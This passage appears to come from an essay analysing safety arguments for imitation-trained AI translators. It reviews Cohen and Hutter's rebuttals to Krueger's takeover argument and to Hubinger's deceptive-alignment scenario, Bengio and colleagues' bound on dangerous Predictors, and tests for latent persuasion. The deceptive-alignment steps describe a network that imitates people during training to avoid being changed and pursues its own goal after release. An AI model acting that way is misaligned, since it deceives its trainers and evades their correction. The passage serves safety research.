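Real networks rarely keep their skills so separate. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If its developers stop training it on recordings, it gets worse at naming artists, because the parameters shared by both tasks adapt to pictures. A translator could lose some of its persuasive skill in the same accidental way. But honest explanation requires many of the same abilities, such as judging what readers know and which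 example will make a point clear, so training would tend to preserve them.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. The study fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. It compared the model's activations before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity stayed at 0.96 or higher throughout. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. On these features, the similarity for the logic task fell to 0.56 in a late layer.

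Fine-tuning therefore left most of the model's activity unchanged but altered some features, including ones unrelated to the task. This fits the idea that old skills mostly remain, with some accidental damage. But Chopra tested one small model, did not study translation, and measured features instead of abilities. The autoencoder was also trained on the original model, so it may describe the fine-tuned one less well.

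In a more direct, behavioural test, developers could instruct a copy of the finished translator to persuade, or fine-tune the copy on a few dozen persuasive texts. If it became persuasive much faster than a model that had never read such texts, translation training had left the skill unused without removing it. An unused skill is harmless until something activates it, but a note about the reader or an unusual report might do so, and the training pairs contain no examples to prevent this.

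### Whether an imitator could have a goal of its own

Some researchers worry that a network trained to imitate people might even contain a part that pursues a goal. Such a part could fit the pairs perfectly and then behave differently after release. Two of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter try to rebut are especially relevant to a translator.

The argument they attribute to David Krueger, from a 2019 post, has four steps:

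1. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler description than "achieve X as a person would".
2. An imitator will therefore find that some of the human behaviour in its data is most simply described as the best way to achieve X.
3. In similar situations, it will do whatever achieves X best, instead of what a person would do.
4. The best way to achieve most things involves taking control of humanity and its resources.

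Cohen and Hutter reply that no person has ever behaved in the way the last step describes. Even someone who agonises over the wording of a paper does not first take over the world to make sure it comes out well. A good imitator could easily tell the two kinds of behaviour apart. Its model of the data also has to fit the whole dataset, and "people act like people, except in a few situations where they act perfectly" is a clumsy explanation. If a dataset contained only perfect behaviour, the imitator could not tell the difference, but people would not know how to assemble such a dataset.

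This reply is strong because taking over the world is so unlike anything in the data. It is weaker for everyday persuasion, because the demonstrators did try to persuade, and some were nearly as good at it as anyone could be. Suppose the sales staff chose the most persuasive wording 98% of the time. A model that chose it 99.5% of the time would have an average loss only about 0.013 per text higher than a faithful model that matched the staff's rate. After 100 sales texts, the evidence would favour the faithful model by about 3.6 to 1.

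The difference would hardly matter on familiar reports, where the two models write almost the same texts and so have almost the same influence. It could matter more on a new kind of report. A model that had learned to write like the sales staff might copy their usual phrases, while one that had learned to use whatever sells best might find a new and more effective pitch. Cohen and Hutter's reply does not rule this out, and they do not claim that it does.

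Another of the six arguments comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues on what they call deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples are about reinforcement learning, and that it says only that such a thing might happen. Adapted to imitation, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training might produce a network with a goal-directed part that sees each input and controls the output.
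2. This part believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its parameters change, and that its outputs after release will affect the world.
3. These beliefs are true, so a capable network will tend to arrive at them.
4. During training, the part therefore imitates people well, so that training does not change it.
5. After release, it pursues its own goal.

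Cohen and Hutter's first objection is that training gives the part no reason to believe that its choices affect anything outside the computation. During training, the part receives an input, the network computes an output, and the computation ends. Nothing the part receives shows its outputs changing the outside world. It would do its job just as well if it assumed that its choices affected only the computation, and this assumption is simpler.

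Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator of people could know a great deal about the world, including that computers run AI systems, and still lack what it needs to plan. A description of the world, however complete, covers only what actually happens. To plan, an agent also has to know what would happen if it acted differently, so it needs an extra assumption that connects its possible choices to the world. A translator built from a general language model would need this assumption too, even though it would have read descriptions of how companies train and release such models. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion depends on a judgement about which assumption is simpler. It is somewhat weaker for a translator that developers retrain on later texts, because those texts may contain traces of what earlier translators wrote.

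Their other objection is that training would gradually remove the goal-directed part. To imitate people, the network must also contain a part that works out what a person would write, and as long as training continues, the goal-directed part can only approve that answer. "A rock could do that", they write, and the goal-directed part's parameters would reduce the loss more if they did something useful, such as spotting exceptions. The part cannot protect itself, because any other choice would raise the loss and bring larger changes, and constant approval gives it no control over the small changes that every update makes.

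Cohen and Hutter say this argument is not conclusive. It depends on how the network is built, and is harder to make when the network uses the same parameters to imitate people and to decide whether to imitate them. They still expect this decision-making ability to fade, because nothing in training uses it.

Both sides of this dispute are arguing about human extinction. Cohen and Hutter start by observing that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very bad imitation of a person. The same can't be said of persuasion, which people practise every day. If the rebuttals succeed, they make it unlikely that a translation model secretly plans to influence its readers, but they do not address influence it might have without planning to.

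### A bound on dangerous models

Bengio and colleagues approach hidden goals by asking how common dangerous models are. They call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers at all. This remains the test even with a guardrail, a check that withholds any answer the Predictor itself rates as too risky. They prove that at every step of training

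P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R and C are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into bands with similar loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the parameters have their random starting values. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

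They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies might have to pass 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users to cause them severe harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Errors with a common cause are far more likely to occur together. For example, a tendency to underrate one kind of harm could produce all 10,000.

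They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points toward dangerous Predictors. Training could still concentrate on them if they shared some feature that it favours for other reasons.

The proof is short, and most of the argument depends on these two expectations, neither of which they have proved. The theorem assumes that C is finite, and it is reassuring only if C × R is small. They say that nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice. Experiments could show that R is large, by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss, but could not by themselves show that R is small. They also assume that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor gave ideal answers. That assumption might fail, because many answers that are acceptable one at a time could still add up to harm.

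The bound does not help with ordinary promotion by a translator. All the models with the lowest loss on the pairs promote compounds about 30% of the time, because the demonstrators did. If "dangerous" means promoting at least a quarter of the time, R is 1 for these models and the bound is uninformative. The rarity argument works only for harms that a model would be unlikely to cause unless something had selected it to cause them. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude uncoordinated mistakes from their scope.

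The starting point also matters. R describes Predictors whose parameters start at random values, and plausibly few of these would carry out a complicated harmful plan by chance. If training starts from a general language model instead, the model has already learned from people's writing how to persuade someone over many sentences, and possibly over many conversations, so the share of dangerous models near that starting point could be much higher.

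Bengio and colleagues have a different reason for not starting the Predictor from a pretrained language model. They want its factual statements to get their meaning from data that separate facts from claims, and they want the Predictor to be uncertain wherever those data do not settle the meaning. They do suggest fine-tuning a pretrained model with their method as an experiment, to see whether it becomes safer or reasons better. A translator's developers could hardly start from nothing, because 1,000 pairs are far too few to teach a network to write fluently.

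### Comparing translators outside the list

Developers can test for some of the behavior that the pairs leave undetermined. Bengio and colleagues propose testing their claims by training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. A translator's developers could train ten translators on the same pairs, from different base models where possible, and give them reports unlike any in the training pairs, including reports that mention the reader and old reports whose hidden faults are now known.

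If six translators report a fault and four say that the compound works, the pairs do not determine which to write. The developers could then ask an expert who knows about the fault to write that report, and retrain with the new pair added. Here the disagreement guides the choice of new pairs, much as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed their imitator to request help when its plausible models disagree. The process does not use readers' reactions, so it is compatible with premise 3.

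Agreement among translators is weaker evidence, because ten translators built from similar language models may all simulate the same chemist and miss the same fault. Old reports can only include faults that somebody eventually found, but the solver is most valuable where nobody has yet been able to check it.
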